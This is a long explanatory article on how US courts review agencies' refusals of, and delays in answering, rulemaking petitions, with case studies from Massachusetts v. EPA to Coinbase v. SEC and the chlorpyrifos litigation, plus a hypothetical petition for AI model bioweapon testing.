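EPA's first ground failed because the act defines an air pollutant to include "any" physical or chemical substance that enters the outdoor air. Stevens readily concluded that greenhouse gases fit this definition. Later Congresses had declined to pass binding limits, but he thought this was no evidence of what earlier ones had meant by section 202(a)(1). He also distinguished the tobacco case. If the FDA had had authority over tobacco, it would have had to ban it, whereas EPA would only limit emissions and would have to consider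 cost and allow time for new technology. The FDA had also repeatedly told Congress that it could not regulate tobacco, while EPA had never disclaimed power over greenhouse gases before 2003. As for fuel economy, Stevens thought two agencies with overlapping duties could avoid inconsistent rules.

On the second ground, Stevens wrote that the Court had "neither the expertise nor the authority" to evaluate EPA's policy judgments. He rejected them because they did not address the question Congress had given EPA, which was whether greenhouse gases contribute to air pollution that may endanger health or welfare.

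| EPA's reason for refusing | Why the Court rejected it |
|---|---|
| The President preferred voluntary programs, new technology and more research | These had no bearing on whether the gases contribute to climate change. If the act limited the President's ability to pursue other priorities, Congress had designed it that way |
| Regulating cars alone would be inefficient and piecemeal | This had no bearing on that question either. In discussing standing, the Court added that agencies usually tackle large problems in steps |
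| Limits might weaken negotiations with developing countries | The President's foreign affairs powers do not include refusing to carry out domestic laws. In 1987 Congress had given climate diplomacy to the State Department, and EPA had not shown that it consulted that department |
| The science was uncertain | Uncertainty would justify inaction only if it was so profound that EPA could not make a reasoned judgment, and EPA had to say so |

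After the ruling, EPA had three options. It could find that the gases endanger the public, and the act would then require it to regulate them. It could find that they do not contribute to climate change, or it could give a reasonable explanation of why it could not or would not decide. The Court did not order EPA to find endangerment, and it left open whether policy concerns could affect what EPA did if it made that finding. It also recognized that EPA had wide latitude over the timing and content of its rules.

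Stevens did not fully define what counts as a reasonable explanation for not deciding. His only example was profound uncertainty. He also wrote that agencies have broad discretion over how to use their limited resources and staff, so EPA might have been able to argue that it had to deal with more urgent pollutants first. But EPA did not give that reason in its denial, and under *Chenery* the Court could not supply it.

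### Justice Scalia's dissent

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, argued that section 202(a)(1) requires EPA to set standards once it has judged a pollutant dangerous, but does not require it to make that judgment whenever someone files a petition. He pointed out that Congress knows how to let private parties compel an agency to act when it wants to.

Scalia agreed that when EPA makes the judgment, it must base that judgment on whether the pollutant is dangerous. But he saw putting off the judgment as a separate decision, and Congress had not listed the acceptable reasons for delay. He thought an agency ought to consider the effects on foreign policy and other government programs before it enters a new field. He was willing to assume that EPA needed some reasonable basis for waiting, but he objected that the majority had accepted only one, profound scientific uncertainty,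 without support in the statute's text or in earlier cases.

Scalia also thought EPA had met even that test. He reprinted several paragraphs of the denial in which EPA discussed natural variation in the climate, weaknesses in the models, and the difficulty of predicting future emissions and their effects on health. He could not "conceive of what else the Court would like EPA to say". Stevens replied that EPA had said only that standards would not be effective or appropriate "at this time", and had not said whether it knew enough to judge the danger.

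Stevens has the better argument about uncertainty. EPA described the gaps in the science at length but never concluded that they prevented it from making a judgment. Congress had also amended section 202(a)(1) in 1977 to endorse *Ethyl*, in which the D.C. Circuit had said that regulators should act to prevent harm even when they are not certain that it will otherwise occur. Under that standard, EPA did not need a link that scientists had "unequivocally established".

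Scalia's argument about timing is harder to answer, because the majority identified no words in the statute that limit EPA's reasons for waiting. The best defense of the majority's position is practical. If EPA could put off the judgment for any sensible policy reason, it could indefinitely avoid its duty to regulate by never making the finding that triggers it. Scalia could reply that Congress can solve that problem by setting a deadline.

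The dissenters also disagreed with the majority about EPA's authority. Scalia thought EPA could reasonably read "air pollution" as covering only impurities near the ground. He would have deferred to that reading under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so a judge today would have to decide which reading is best.

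### How much depends on the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act was unusually helpful to the petitioners. It expressly allows people to challenge EPA's final actions in the D.C. Circuit, and it requires EPA to regulate once the agency answers yes to one largely scientific question. A petitioner relying on a looser statute can use only parts of the ruling.

The holding that courts can review refusals is the part that applies most easily to other agencies. Stevens cited the Clean Air Act's own review provision, but he also relied on the APA's requirement that agencies explain a denial and on the petitioners' right to file. He qualified that right slightly, calling it undoubted "at least in the circumstances here". Someone challenging a different agency can usually rely on section 706(2)(A) of the APA, which sets almost the same standard of review as the Clean Air Act.

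Courts can also correct an agency that wrongly believes it has no authority to regulate, even if its statute doesn't require it to. But the challenger may gain nothing from the correction if the agency also gave a valid policy reason for refusing. The petitioners in *Massachusetts* won because both of EPA's grounds for refusing failed.

Whether a policy reason is valid depends much more on the statute. Suppose Congress had said that the Battery Safety Commission "shall" set a standard for any home battery that, in the Commission's judgment, poses an unreasonable risk of fire. The Commission could refuse to require heat cut-offs because it had studied the fires and found the risk too small, but not because a rule would complicate trade talks with countries that export batteries.

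Now suppose the Commission "may" issue any standards it considers appropriate in the public interest. The trade talks would probably be an acceptable reason for refusing, since they plausibly affect the public interest and Congress has not told the Commission to ignore them. A court would still check that the Commission had considered the main evidence and explained its decision rationally. But the Commission could rely on far more reasons, and a petitioner could rarely show that one was irrelevant.

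The word "shall" does not always help a petitioner. If the Commission "shall" issue "such standards as it considers appropriate", it must make a choice, but Congress has put almost no limits on that choice.

The battery statute in the example, which authorized standards without requiring them, falls between these versions. A court might insist that the Commission address the fire risk, since that is the subject Congress gave it. But Scalia's argument about timing would be stronger here than it was in *Massachusetts*, because the Commission has no duty to regulate even dangerous batteries and so would not be evading a duty by dealing with other hazards first.

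### The endangerment finding and its repeal

EPA found in December 2009, ten years after the petition, that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and it issued its first greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in 2010. It published its repeal of the finding and the standards on February 18, 2026. According to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, EPA now argues that the act covers only pollution with direct local or regional effects, that emissions from new vehicles are too small to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile. Massachusetts and more than twenty other states challenged the repeal in March 2026 (D.C. Circuit No. 26-1061). On October 5, the court refused to suspend the repeal or pause the litigation, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for briefing (Climate Litigation Database, *American Public Health Association v.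 EPA*). The 2007 holding on refusals is not directly at issue, because the states are challenging a repeal, not a denied petition. According to *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026), EPA's arguments mainly concern its authority over greenhouse gases, and the Supreme Court rejected several of them in 2007. But EPA also argues that it must consider cost and effectiveness before it decides whether a pollutant endangers the public. If the courts agree, EPA could justify a refusal with some of the considerations that Stevens treated as irrelevant. The case may well reach the Supreme Court, and Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer at Bracewell, thinks officials have made it "pretty clear" that they want that (Bracewell, 2026). All five justices in the 2007 majority have since left the Court.

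## How strictly do courts review refusals now, and what do successful petitioners get?

Courts still defer heavily to agencies that refuse to make rules. The cases since *Massachusetts v. EPA* have depended mostly on how well the agency explained its denial of the petition. An agency usually wins if it shows that it considered the problem and names the work it would rather do first. It may lose if it says only that it disagrees or is busy. Even then, the court will normally send the petition back to the agency without ordering a rule.

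### Refusals based on other priorities

EPA did not cite limited money or staff when it refused to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, but it did in a later dispute over coal mines.

In June 2010, WildEarth Guardians and other environmental groups petitioned EPA to regulate air pollution from coal mines. They argued that the mines produced 10.5% of US methane emissions and that people had seen orange clouds of nitrogen dioxide around mining operations. Under the Clean Air Act, the head of EPA "shall" list a category of pollution sources if, in his judgment, it contributes significantly to air pollution that may endanger the public. EPA must then propose standards for new sources within a year.

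EPA denied the petition in April 2013 without deciding whether coal mines endangered anyone. In a five-page letter, it explained that the responsible office's budget had fallen by 12% in real terms since 2006 and its staff had shrunk. The office had 45 national rules to review or issue by September 2014 and faced challenges to 15 others. EPA said it would deal first with transportation and electricity, which produced more than 60% of US greenhouse gas emissions, compared with about 1% from coal mines.

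The groups argued that *Massachusetts* did not let EPA put off a scientific judgment for reasons like these. Judge Harry Edwards, writing for a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel, rejected that argument in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2014). EPA had not denied having authority to regulate coal mines. Its priorities also served the statute's purpose, since working on a minor source first might leave more pollution overall. The statute required EPA to revise the list only "from time to time," so Edwards treated the denial as a decision about timing.

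After *WildEarth*, an agency can postpone a scientific judgment because it has more important work to do, at least when that work serves the same statute. This gives agencies part of what Justice Scalia wanted in his *Massachusetts* dissent. Judge Edwards set no limit on how long EPA could wait. But EPA's reasons described its workload in 2013, so it would need new ones to refuse a similar petition today.

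### The SEC's one-paragraph refusal

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also cited other priorities when it refused a petition from Coinbase, which runs a trading platform for cryptocurrencies and other digital assets, but the SEC lost in court.

Companies that issue securities, such as shares, generally have to register them and publish information about the business. Exchanges and brokers that handle securities have to register too. Whether a digital asset counts as a security usually depends on whether people are investing money in a common enterprise and expect to profit from someone else's efforts, a test the Supreme Court set in 1946.

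In July 2022, Coinbase asked the SEC for rules on when digital assets are securities and how companies dealing in them could comply with the law. It argued that the existing rules did not work for this technology. For example, a decentralized network may have nobody in charge to register an asset or make the required disclosures. Brokers must also keep "physical possession or control" of many of their customers' securities, and the rules did not recognize holding a digital asset's cryptographic keys as possession or control.

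The SEC had still not answered Coinbase's petition in June 2023, when it sued the company for operating as an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency. Coinbase had already sued the SEC over the delay. The SEC denied the petition in a single paragraph in December 2023.

In *Coinbase, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that the SEC's denial of Coinbase's rulemaking petition was arbitrary and capricious. Judge Thomas Ambro accepted that courts review such refusals more deferentially than almost anything else agencies do. He also thought any of the SEC's three reasons could have justified the refusal if the SEC had explained that reason.

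| The SEC's reason | What was missing |
|---|---|
| It disagreed that the existing rules were unworkable | Any explanation of why it disagreed |
| Its other work on digital assets might provide useful information | Why it preferred to wait for that information despite the problems Coinbase described |
| It had other regulatory priorities | Which ones mattered more, and why |

The SEC's lawyers tried to fill the first gap in court by arguing that judges had applied securities law to digital assets for years without finding it unworkable. But the SEC had not given that reason in its denial, so under the Chenery principle the court would not consider it.

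To show that it had other priorities, the SEC had pointed to all its other work, which its lawyers described as 43 rules on its agenda. Ambro contrasted this with a 2004 case in which the Third Circuit upheld a refusal by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to regulate metalworking fluids. OSHA had named three more urgent projects and explained that each dealt with a more dangerous substance. Quoting an earlier case about egg labels, Ambro warned that if an agency could simply list all its pending rules, its discretion over resources would become a "blanket exception" to review.

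The SEC objected that the APA requires only a "brief statement" of the grounds for a denial, but Ambro did not require a long one. Coinbase wanted the SEC to address each practical problem in its petition, but Ambro wrote in a footnote that a well-reasoned explanation of why the SEC had higher priorities or needed more information would probably be enough. The SEC could therefore have won with a letter like the one EPA sent to WildEarth Guardians.

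The requirement is modest but has some value. Once EPA had written that coal mines produced 1% of greenhouse gas emissions and other sources more than 60%, anyone could check the figures and argue about whether they were the right comparison, which nobody could do with the SEC's paragraph.

### Why the court would not order a rule

Coinbase also lost two broader arguments that would have required the SEC to start a rulemaking. It argued that the SEC had changed its policy by suing digital-asset companies and therefore had to make rules first. Ambro replied that agencies can generally choose between making rules and developing the law case by case. If the SEC went too far in a particular suit, the company could defend itself there.

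Coinbase also argued that digital assets had undermined the factual basis of the existing rules. Petitioners had won on this ground in *Geller*, over the cable rules, and in *American Horse*, over the chains on show horses. But in both cases, later events had cast doubt on a fact the agency had said it was relying on. Coinbase could not identify any rule that the SEC had justified by saying every new company would be able to comply.

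Even after finding the denial arbitrary, the court refused to order a rulemaking. Coinbase argued that a remand was pointless because the SEC was hostile to the industry and would act only if a court forced it to. But Coinbase's interests were mainly economic, whereas the typical case for ordering a rulemaking, according to Ambro, is an extreme delay that endangers human lives. His example was a 2002 decision about hexavalent chromium, a carcinogen. OSHA had begun work on a stricter limit in 1993 and still had no rule almost ten years later, although it estimated that exposure over a working lifetime could cause between 88 and 342 extra cancer deaths per thousand workers.

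Judge Stephanos Bibas joined the opinion and wrote a concurrence about the constitutional right to fair notice of what the law forbids. He noted that the SEC sued Coinbase and a rival exchange, Binance, one day apart. In each suit, it identified as securities some assets that it left out of the other suit, even though both exchanges listed them. The SEC also used Coinbase's questionnaire for screening assets as evidence that the company knew the law. At the hearing, the SEC's lawyer would not say whether Bitcoin and Ether, the two best-known digital assets, were securities.

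Bibas thought courts should block penalties that a company could not reasonably have foreseen. But he agreed that this was a defense against enforcement, not a reason to force the SEC to make a rule. He wrote that the SEC might not need a rule, because it could simply state its position. His argument helps companies that fear punishment under unclear law much more than it helps members of the public who want an agency to regulate someone else.

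### Evidence that a court cannot check

An agency can explain its refusal in detail and still lose if its evidence does not support the explanation. In August 2015, Flyers Rights, a passengers' organization, asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set a minimum size for airline seats and the space between them. The average distance between rows had shrunk from 35 inches to 31, and to 28 on some planes, while passengers had grown larger. Flyers Rights argued that this could slow an emergency evacuation and cause health problems such as blood clots.

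The FAA denied the petition in February 2016, saying that seat spacing did not affect the speed of evacuations. But the studies it disclosed to support this had not examined whether smaller seats and larger passengers slowed evacuations. The FAA also relied on manufacturers' tests but kept the results secret because the companies considered them proprietary.

In *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. FAA* (2017), the D.C. Circuit sent the safety question back to the FAA because an agency cannot defend a refusal with evidence that neither the petitioner nor the court can see, or with studies that address a different question. Judge Patricia Millett wrote that the record behind a refusal "can be slim, but it cannot be vacuous", which Judge Ambro later quoted against the SEC. The court upheld the FAA's refusal to regulate seats for comfort and general health, which the agency had treated as less urgent.

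The D.C. Circuit took a similar approach in *Environmental Health Trust v. FCC* (2021). Several groups had submitted studies that appeared to show harm from radio-frequency radiation at levels below the FCC's exposure limits. The FCC kept the limits unchanged, largely because the FDA had reviewed the evidence and saw no need for change. The court found that inadequate because the FCC had not explained why the FDA rejected the studies. So an agency can rely on another agency's expertise, but it must be able to explain how that agency reached its conclusion.

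### How little explanation is enough?

The egg-label case that Ambro quoted, *Compassion Over Killing v. FDA* (2017), shows how little an agency may need to write to justify refusing a petition. In 2006, an animal welfare group asked the FDA to require egg cartons to state whether the hens were caged. It argued that existing labels misled shoppers and that eggs from caged hens were less nutritious and more likely to carry salmonella. The FDA refused in 2013, saying the evidence was insufficient and it had more important uses for its resources.

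The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the FDA's refusal, though it thought the agency had only barely explained itself. The court required the FDA to show clearly that it had considered the problem and to give a reasonable explanation for not acting. The FDA had at least said what it thought was wrong with the petitioners' evidence. The SEC had not done that with Coinbase's, and this difference probably explains the results better than any disagreement between the two courts about the law.

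It is still hard to predict whether a court will accept a weak explanation for a refusal. In *McKinney v. Collins*, the Federal Circuit, which hears challenges to rules on veterans' benefits, upheld a refusal by the Department of Veterans Affairs. The petitioner then asked the Supreme Court to require stricter review by overruling the "extremely limited" and "highly deferential" standard from *Massachusetts*. In the question to the justices, reproduced on Fed Circuit Blog's *McKinney v. Collins* page, the petitioner called the right to petition "illusory" and described agencies that leave petitions unanswered for years and then deny them without addressing the main point. The Court declined to hear the case on June 1, 2026.

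That order does not mean the justices approve of the standard, but lower courts must continue to apply it. Overruling the standard might not have helped petitioners much anyway, because the D.C. Circuit was already using similar language in *WWHT* in 1981, and its reasons for deference do not depend on *Massachusetts*. A Court willing to reopen that 2007 decision might also have reconsidered its holding that courts can review refusals at all, which helps petitioners.

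### Refusals in favor of another approach

Agencies also tend to win when they can show that they are addressing the problem in another way. In *Defenders of Wildlife v. Gutierrez* (2008), conservation groups had asked the National Marine Fisheries Service for emergency speed limits on ships to protect right whales. The Service refused because emergency limits would take staff away from a broader rule it was already preparing. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in July, and the Service issued speed limits that October. Edwards cited the case in *WildEarth* as a similar example of an agency pursuing its statutory duty in its own way.

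An agency's alternative to the requested rule can also be a study. Food & Water Watch and other groups asked EPA in 2017 for stricter water pollution rules for large livestock farms. EPA refused in 2023, saying it would first study the problem and set up a group of advisers, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal in 2024. An agency that refuses a petition about a new or disputed risk could easily give the same reason, and a court would probably accept it if the agency had begun the study.

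The hardest case of this kind is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. FDA* (2014), on antibiotics in animal feed, in which the federal appeals court in New York upheld the FDA's preference for a voluntary program. The Supreme Court had rejected that kind of reason in *Massachusetts*, so the two rulings are consistent only if the statutes require different things. Like EPA, the FDA had to act once it found a danger, in this case by withdrawing approval of a drug it found unsafe. But the majority held that the FDA makes this finding only after a hearing, and the statute did not specify when the agency had to hold one.

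Chief Judge Robert Katzmann objected in dissent that an agency could then avoid its duty by never holding the hearing, however dangerous it believed the drug to be. Stevens avoided this problem in *Massachusetts* by limiting EPA's reasons for delay. Lynch's majority opinion is defensible because contested hearings over each drug would have taken years, and the FDA thought working with manufacturers would be faster. But the court had no way to hold the FDA to that prediction if the manufacturers did not cooperate.

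The companies did cooperate, and by January 2017 they had stopped selling medically important antibiotics to make animals grow faster. According to FDA figures, sales of these antibiotics for farm animals fell 33% between 2016 and 2017, then rose 9% the next year. Farmers could still use many of the drugs to prevent disease in healthy animals, a use the petitioners had also wanted to restrict.

### What petition counts can and cannot show

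No central office tracks how many rulemaking petitions agencies receive, how long they take to answer, or how many they grant. Jason Schwartz and Richard Revesz studied the subject for the Administrative Conference in 2014. The Conference concluded that few agencies had official procedures for handling petitions, and the Congressional Research Service repeats this finding in its overview. The Conference also found that most petitions come from sophisticated stakeholders and few from ordinary people.

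Some agencies, including the SEC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, have kept public lists of petitions and their status. PEER, a group that represents government environmental workers, complained that EPA did not. PEER also reported, based on EPA documents it had obtained in an unrelated lawsuit, that one EPA office had left some petitions pending for decades.

Even complete figures would not show how often petitions work. An agency can grant a petition, start a rulemaking and never finish it. It can also deny a petition and adopt most of the proposal later, as the fisheries agency did for right whales. And sometimes it grants a petition because it already wanted to do what the petitioner asked. *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda* (Walters 2019) describes a petition that electric utilities and industry associations filed after the Trump administration took office in 2017, asking EPA to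 reconsider parts of an Obama-era rule on coal ash. EPA granted it within four months. This petition would be counted as a success, but the election probably mattered more.

Court decisions are also an unrepresentative sample, because they leave out petitioners who could not afford to sue and agencies that changed their minds before a judge ruled. The cases here can show which explanations courts accept, but not how likely a typical petitioner is to win.

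### What happened after the rulings

| Petition | Filed | Refused | Court ruling | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases from cars | 1999 | 2003 | 2007, petitioners won | Standards in 2010, repealed in 2026 |
| Antibiotics in animal feed | 1999 and 2005 | 2011 | 2014, petitioners lost | Voluntary limits by 2017 |
| Egg labels | 2006 | 2013 | 2017, petitioners lost | The refusal stood |
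| Pollution from coal mines | 2010 | 2013 | 2014, petitioners lost | The refusal stood |
| Airline seats | 2015 | 2016 | 2017, petitioners won in part | Second refusal in 2018 |
| Digital assets | 2022 | 2023 | 2025, petitioner won in part | Proposed rules in August 2026 |

In July 2018, the FAA denied Flyers Rights' petition again, this time with a better explanation. It described the evacuation tests in more detail and argued that tighter rows do not slow an evacuation, because passengers can leave their seats before the crew has opened the exits and the aisle has cleared. The petitioners got further with Congress, which in October 2018 gave the FAA a year to set the minimum seat dimensions "necessary" for passenger safety. The FAA missed the deadline, but in 2023 the D.C. Circuit refused to order a rule because it was not clear that safety required any change.

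Coinbase got much more than a better explanation, but the court was probably not responsible. After the ruling, the law firm Ropes & Gray wrote in *Third Circuit Coinbase Decision Pressures SEC on Crypto Rulemaking* (2025) that the SEC might satisfy the court with a fuller explanation that still left the main questions open. Jones Day's *Unanimous Third Circuit Spurs Opportunity, Orders SEC To Justify Crypto Rulemaking Refusal* (2025) suggested that the decision invited swift action from the agency's new leaders.

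The new leaders did act quickly. The SEC set up a digital assets task force on January 21, 2025, eight days after the ruling and one day after President Trump took office. In February, the SEC (2025) dropped its case against Coinbase, giving the task force's pending work as the reason. In March, Coinbase told the task force in a letter, *There Must Be Some Way Out of Here* (2025), that it was "extremely pleased" with the change. Coinbase mentioned its 2022 petition but said that its views had since changed and that the SEC could settle many questions through guidance.

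In March 2026 the SEC published its interpretation of which digital assets are securities. On August 18 it proposed a set of rules called Regulation Crypto Assets (Free Writings, *SEC Proposes New Regulation Crypto Assets*, 2026). The rules would let companies raise money by selling certain digital assets under special requirements, and would set conditions under which an asset stops being subject to the securities laws. The SEC does not appear to have formally answered the petition that the Third Circuit sent back.

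The SEC changed course on many other issues at the same time, so it would very likely have made a similar proposal even if Coinbase had lost. The ruling may have given the new leaders a convenient reason to move faster, but the timing suggests that the election led to the proposal.

A remand can matter more when the court corrects a legal error or the evidence contradicts the agency. After *Massachusetts*, EPA could not simply repeat its original reasons for refusing. A change of president also helped, since EPA did not make its endangerment finding until the first year of the Obama administration.

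After *American Horse*, the Department of Agriculture lowered the maximum weight of the chains that trainers could put on horses' legs to six ounces. The Auburn study had found injuries from heavier chains but not from six-ounce ones. The association still wanted a complete ban, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the six-ounce limit in 1990. The remand had forced the department to address a study it had tried to dismiss in two sentences, and the department changed the rule about as far as the study supported.

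In *To the Chevron Station* (1990), Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott followed cases that federal appeals courts had sent back to agencies in the mid-1980s and found that the challengers eventually obtained major changes in about 40% of them. This suggests that agencies often do more than improve their wording after a remand. The rate is probably lower for refused petitions, because the study covered many kinds of agency decisions, and repeating a refusal is easier than repairing a rule that a court has rejected.

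A petitioner who wins only because the agency explained too little should expect another refusal with a fuller explanation, unless the agency's leaders or the evidence have changed. Even a favorable change may not last or satisfy everyone. More than four years after Coinbase filed its petition, the SEC's crypto rules are still only a proposal. Coinbase has asked the SEC to let companies raise more money under them, according to EconoTimes' *Coinbase Seeks $120 Million Tier 1 Limit in SEC Crypto Plan* (2026). Law360's *SEC Crypto Offering Plan Draws State Outcry, Industry Ideas* reports that states and watchdog groups want the proposal withdrawn because they consider its exemptions dangerous.

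## What can be done when an agency never answers?

Coinbase and Flyers Rights could each challenge an agency's stated reasons for denying its petition. A petitioner who gets no reply has no stated reasons to compare with the evidence, and usually no final action to challenge under section 704 of the APA. They can only ask a court to decide whether the agency has taken too long.

### What a court can order

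*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) limits these suits to discrete actions that the law requires, such as answering a petition. Making a particular rule usually doesn't qualify, because most statutes let the agency decide whether to make one. The U.S. Supreme Court added in a footnote that a delay can't be unreasonable if the law never required the action. So someone who has waited ten years for a discretionary rule can sue to make the agency answer their petition, but not to make it issue the rule.

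An agency's own plans rarely create a duty either. The environmental groups in *Norton* also complained that the Bureau of Land Management had not followed its land use plans. The Court treated those plans as statements of priorities that the Bureau could set aside if money ran short or something more urgent came up. If a regulator published a roadmap promising AI testing standards by next spring, a court probably couldn't hold it to that date.

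### The six factors in *TRAC*

Courts usually judge delay by six factors from the D.C. Circuit's *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (*TRAC*, 1984). In that case, consumer groups had asked the FCC in July 1979 to find out whether AT&T earned more from long-distance service in 1978 than the FCC allowed. The FCC collected comments by the end of 1979 and then did nothing for almost five years. It told a congressman to expect a staff recommendation in the fall of 1981, later moved the date to the summer of 1984, and missed both dates.

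Judge Harry Edwards, who later wrote the *WildEarth* opinion, first explained why the court could hear the case without a final decision. If courts had to wait for one, an agency could avoid review by never deciding. Judges can also assess a delay without considering the merits of the request. If a statute sends challenges to an agency's final decisions directly to an appeals court, a suit over delay belongs there too. The petitioner asks that court for mandamus, an order compelling an official to perform a legal duty.

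Edwards drew the six factors from earlier cases and admitted that they were sometimes vague. He didn't apply them to the FCC, which had promised during the lawsuit to decide the 1978 question by November 30, 1984. The court kept the case open and told the FCC to report on its progress every 60 days.

### An AI petition after 18 months

Suppose Congress has authorized an agency to set safety standards for AI models but set no deadline for answering petitions. A group of biologists petitions the agency for a rule requiring outside experts to test whether each new frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. Eighteen months later, the agency has posted the petition for public comment and done nothing else.

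| *TRAC* factor | How it applies to the AI petition |
|---|---|
| The time taken must follow a "rule of reason" | Helps the agency. Eighteen months is not long for a difficult new subject |
| A timetable or other sign of the speed Congress expected can define what is reasonable | Helps the agency, because the statute has no timetable |
| Delay is less tolerable when it affects health and welfare than in economic regulation | Helps the biologists, but less so if all the agency's work concerns safety |
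| The court should consider the effect on competing or more important work | Helps the agency if the same few experts are already writing another urgent standard |
| The court should consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly | Helps the biologists if they have good evidence that current models provide real assistance |
| The court need not find any impropriety | Helps the biologists slightly, because they don't have to prove that the agency is stalling on purpose |

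The biologists would probably not get an immediate order. In *TRAC*, Edwards quoted an earlier ruling on a four-year delay, which said that telephone rate cases should take months, or "occasionally a year or two".

A petitioner who has waited years can still lose in court because the agency has competing work. The Mashpee, a tribe in Massachusetts, had waited years for the Bureau of Indian Affairs to decide whether to recognize it. In 2001 the Bureau had ten petitions waiting for active consideration, and government auditors estimated that it could take 15 years to resolve them all. A trial judge ordered the Bureau to act on the Mashpee's petition, but the D.C. Circuit (2003) overturned the order because the judge had given too little weight to the other tribes in the queue.

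The biologists would have a better case if the agency had missed dates it set for itself or had publicly agreed that the danger was serious. Even without such evidence, the court might ask the agency when it planned to answer.

### If the statute had set a deadline

Suppose the statute required an answer within 180 days. The agency would be a year late, and the biologists could easily prove that it had broken the law. But courts disagree about what they must do next. As Biber explains in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, the D.C. Circuit uses the *TRAC* factors to choose a remedy even after an agency misses a deadline, while other courts use them only when there is no deadline.

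The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, takes the stricter view. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), it held that when an agency misses a firm deadline set by Congress, a court must order the agency to act, even if the agency lacks money.

The D.C. Circuit is more forgiving of missed deadlines. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the FDA had missed a 180-day deadline for deciding on generic drug applications, but the court refused to order faster action because that would only have moved Barr ahead of other applicants. In a 1999 mine-safety case, the government had spent eight years on a step with a 90-day limit, and the court ordered only progress reports.

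Biber argues that a clear command from Congress should outweigh an agency's concerns about resources. If agencies can quietly ignore deadlines, people who benefit from a law will struggle to notice that nobody is carrying it out. That is a good argument for the Tenth Circuit's rule, though the rule also lets whoever sues first take staff from everyone else's petitions.

With a deadline, the biologists would very likely get an order in Denver and would have a much better chance in Washington.

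### Coinbase's suit to get an answer

Rollins's *Have the SEC's Delay Tactics Made Its Petition for Rulemaking Process Vulnerable* describes mandamus suits over unanswered rulemaking petitions as rare. Coinbase filed one in April 2023, nine months after asking the SEC for rules on digital assets. Coinbase argued that the SEC had already made up its mind, because the agency was suing crypto companies and its chair had said that existing law was adequate. It asked the Third Circuit to order the SEC to act within seven days.

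On June 6, the day the SEC sued Coinbase, the court asked the SEC whether it had decided to deny the petition and, if not, how much longer it needed. The SEC replied in *In re Coinbase, Inc* (2023) that it had not decided and that only a majority vote of the commissioners could deny a petition. It pointed out that no statute set a deadline and that the petition contained 50 main questions and 60 subquestions, but no draft rule. It offered to report back by October 11 because staff expected to make a recommendation within 120 days.

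The Third Circuit accepted that offer on June 20 in *In re Coinbase, Inc* (2023) and kept the case open without ruling on the delay. The SEC reported on October 11 that its staff had made a recommendation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *3rd Circuit Rules for Coinbase* (2025). The commissioners denied the petition on December 15, and the court then dismissed the delay suit as moot, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *In re Coinbase* (2023) page.

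Coinbase got its answer almost 17 months after filing the petition, without winning the delay suit. The court's questions probably hurried the SEC, and the one-paragraph denial gave Coinbase a decision it could challenge. Suing early may be worthwhile for a well-funded petitioner, even if the delay is too short to win a mandamus order.

Courts have more leverage when an agency wants to keep an existing rule. In 2008, six years after telling the FCC to explain the legal basis for a set of telephone payment rules, the D.C. Circuit ordered it to do so by a fixed date or lose the rules. The FCC had kept the rules in force the whole time, and it met the deadline. That threat wouldn't work against an agency that doesn't want to regulate AI, because there would be no rule for the court to strike down.

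### The chlorpyrifos petition

Farmers have used chlorpyrifos, an insecticide, on dozens of crops since 1965. EPA sets limits, called tolerances, on how much of it may remain on food. In September 2007, Pesticide Action Network North America and the Natural Resources Defense Council asked EPA to revoke all chlorpyrifos tolerances. The groups cited research, including a study by Columbia University, that linked exposure before birth to developmental problems in children.

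| Date | What happened | Approximate years since the petition |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | The Ninth Circuit refused to order an answer | 6 |
| August 2015 | The court ordered EPA to respond by October 31 | 8 |
| March 2017 | EPA denied the petition | 9½ |
| July 2019 | EPA rejected objections to the denial | 12 |
| April 2021 | The court ordered EPA to revoke the tolerances or change them to safe levels | 13½ |
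| August 2021 | EPA revoked them all | 14 |
| November 2023 | The Eighth Circuit, based in St. Louis, struck down the revocation | 16 |
| December 2024 | EPA proposed revoking tolerances for all but 11 crops | 17 |

The groups lost in 2013 largely because EPA had a "concrete timeline" for answering by February 2014. The court also gave the threat to health less weight because nearly everything EPA does concerns health. By the time the Ninth Circuit decided *In re Pesticide Action Network North America* (2015), EPA had missed that date and told the court that contamination of drinking water might justify a nationwide ban. Judge Margaret McKeown applied the same six factors, but EPA's broken promises and its own warning about the danger led her to find the delay "egregious".

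EPA proposed a ban that fall, and the court gave it until the end of 2016 to finish. EPA then asked for six more months. In *In re Pesticide Action Network N. Am* (2016), the Ninth Circuit called the nine-year delay "objectively extreme" and allowed three months. Before the new deadline, President Trump took office and EPA denied the petition. The groups had to file objections with EPA before they could challenge the denial in court, and EPA left the objections unanswered too. In *LULAC v. Andrew Wheeler* (2019), the Ninth Circuit gave EPA 90 days to rule on them.

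In its denial, EPA put off deciding whether chlorpyrifos was safe until a routine review of the pesticide, which could have lasted until 2022. In *League of United Latin American Citizens v. Regan* (2021), Judge Jed Rakoff called this another delaying tactic. The statute lets EPA leave a tolerance in place only if it finds the tolerance safe, which EPA had repeatedly been unable to do. The court gave EPA 60 days to revoke the tolerances or to change them and find the new levels safe.

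That order went much further than a court usually can in a delay case. By then, the judges were reviewing a refusal, and they thought the statute left EPA only those two choices. Judge Jay Bybee dissented, arguing that the majority had misread the law and overridden EPA's technical judgment. He also warned that the short deadline would probably determine which option EPA chose.

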